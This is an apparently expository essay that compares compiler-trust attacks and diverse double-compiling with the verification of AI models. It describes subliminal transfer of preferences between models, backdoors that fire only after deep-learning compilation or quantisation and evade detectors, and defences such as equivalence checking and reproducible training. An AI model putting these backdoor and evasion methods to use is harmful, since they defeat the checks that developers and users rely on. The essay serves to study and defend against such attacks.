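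Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model was told to favour, for example, the United Kingdom while answering everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the country or hinted at it, but the preference still reached student models from other families. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which human and AI readers could often spot.

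A teacher model can influence a student by selecting training data as well as by writing it. In a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which Feng and colleagues repeated, the teacher chooses from an existing collection of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. It calculates how much a hidden instruction would shift it towards the better answer in each example, and keeps the examples with the largest shift. Students trained on this selection can pick up the preference in the instruction. So a developer who wants to know a model's ancestry has to record which models wrote, selected or graded its training data, as Wheeler's testers have to record the parent compiler.

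DDC also ends with a comparison, whereas changing the teacher only produces another model, which has whatever traits the new teacher passes on, and there is nothing to compare it with. Thompson's compiler reproduced itself exactly, but Dubiński and colleagues' student models always showed a trait less strongly than their teachers did. If each generation inherited a quarter of the trait, for example, less than 2% of it would remain after three generations.

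### Models that misbehave only after compilation

Companies often compile a model before putting it into service. A deep-learning compiler turns the model into fast code for a particular processor, partly by merging and reordering calculations. These changes would not alter the result in exact arithmetic, but computers round most fractions, so the order of calculations can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

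In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much compilation changed the outputs of three networks that classify images. They used three common compilers and ran 100 random test images through each network before and after compilation, on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. The largest differences in the scores were about one part in a million, and some were far smaller. The labels the networks chose never changed, so a developer who compared only the labels would have seen no problem.

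Chen and colleagues then trained models in which these tiny differences decide how the model reacts to a trigger, in this case a pattern added to the input. The attacker publishes the model and has no access to the compiler. They tested six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware:

- Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance would predict, and four programs for detecting backdoors found nothing.
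- After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the models treated normal inputs exactly as before.

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to seven open language models. Their backdoor needs both an optimised version of the model and a trigger word in the prompt. They tested optimisation by a compiler, by recording and replaying work on graphics processors, and by rounding the weights to eight bits. The average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on the optimisation. All four tasks were choices between two answers, such as whether a treatment is safe, so these figures are weaker evidence about open-ended conversation.

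The closest earlier case is the `sudo` backdoor rather than Thompson's compiler, though the `sudo` backdoor needed a compiler bug. In these attacks, the compiler works as its developers intended, because they accept small rounding differences in return for speed. dybilar's comparison mistakenly matches Thompson's self-copying code with a backdoor that stays in the model's weights, which doesn't carry it into the next version. Nothing in these attacks copies itself, and a deep-learning compiler that passed DDC would still activate the backdoor.

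Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most popular models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. For 31 of them, they found inputs that the model labelled differently after compilation, which they call natural triggers. They searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny difference could reverse the order. Natural triggers cause errors, but they do not give an attacker the control over a model that a planted backdoor does.

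### Comparing a model with its compiled version

The simplest defence is to test the compiled model as well as the original, using the same compiler and settings as in service. This helps against ordinary faults, but a tester who does not know the trigger may still miss the backdoor. A company could also run both versions side by side and compare their answers, as Varan did with differently compiled copies of `sudo`. Running both loses the speed gained by compiling, so this suits only the most sensitive uses.

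Wang and colleagues tested three lightweight defences of their own, and the strongest cut the highest attack success rate to 2%. Attackers who knew about the defence might do better.

Other researchers check the translation itself, much as seL4's developers check what GCC produced. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a method that compares the compiled model with the uncompiled one on many randomly varied inputs and gives a statistical guarantee for each test case. When a real compiler bug caused a model to use a cruder way of reading values between pixels, the method rejected the faulty version on all 30 test inputs, after about 1,000 samples each. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a tool that compares the calculations in two versions of a language model step by step, using rules for when two calculations are equal. Some of these rules have been formally proved,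 but others have only passed random tests, so the tool can wrongly report that two versions are equivalent.

Any such check also has to allow for rounding, but if it ignores differences below one part in a million, it ignores the differences that Chen and colleagues' backdoor depends on. A tester using DDC can avoid this problem by requiring identical bits. That doesn't work for a deep-learning compiler, which changes the bits by design.

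### What would it take to check a model against its training data?

To ask of a model what DDC asks of a binary, let T be the training program, D the data, w₀ the starting weights and r everything else that affects the result, such as the order of the data. The finished weights are then

w = T(D, w₀, r).

A direct equivalent of DDC would train the model again with an independently written training program as T and compare the weights bit for bit. The weights would normally differ even if everybody was honest. Training spreads each calculation over many processors, which may add up their rounded results in a different order from one run to the next, and this can change the last digit of the sum. Each step starts from the result of the step before, so the difference can grow. Another training program would also arrange its sums differently.

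Comparing behaviour instead of weights does not solve the problem, since different starting weights alone can make models behave noticeably differently. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Pythia models of the same size and design differed in how strongly they passed on or picked up a preference.

Making training reproducible means fixing everything in r, including the random numbers, the software versions, the type of processor and the order of every sum. This usually makes training slower. Even keeping accurate records is hard. Pythia's developers published variants that were supposed to have different starting weights, so that researchers could study the effect of the starting point, but Tang and colleagues discovered that the weights were not different. They trained two new variants, matching the original setup as closely as they could, and retrained the standard model so that all three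 came from the same environment. Wheeler had the same kind of problem when he could not rebuild Fedora's GCC from its records.

Repeating a large model's entire training also costs roughly as much as the original run. A developer could instead save the weights at intervals and let an outside checker repeat a random selection of the stretches of training in between. This is cheaper but easier to evade. If the developer tampered with one stretch out of 1,000 and the checker repeated 50, the checker would have a 5% chance of catching it.

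The value of such checks depends on what the checker varies:

| Check | What a match would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| hash of the weights | the file is the one that the developer published | how the developer made it |
| exact repeat on the same software and hardware | nobody changed the weights afterwards or used undisclosed data | tampering in the shared software or hardware |
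| exact repeat on independently built software and hardware | the training tools did not interfere, unless both were tampered with in the same way | anything harmful in the disclosed data and code |

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) states that a hash from a trustworthy source can confirm where a file came from and that its bytes are right, but not that the model behaves well. The last row of the table is the true counterpart of DDC. It would require a training program that specifies every rounding and the order of every sum, so that any correct version of the program produces the same weights.

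Repeating a model's training exactly from the disclosed recipe would help against the attacks on compiled models, because the attacker has to train or edit the model in a special way. Either the recipe would include those steps, where a reviewer could find them, or the repeat would produce different weights.

It would do less against subliminal learning. Someone who read all 90,000 number lists in the French experiment would find no names or French in them, but the student model would still have the backdoor, and repeating the training exactly would reproduce it.

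Reading a compiler's source is useful because each line has a fixed meaning, so a careful reader can work out what the program will do. This let Wheeler define what it means for a binary to correspond exactly to its source. Training data, by contrast, consists of examples, and readers have no rule for predicting how a model trained on them will respond to a prompt they do not cover. Even if developers verified the training run, they would still have to test the finished model to find out, including the compiled version that people will use.
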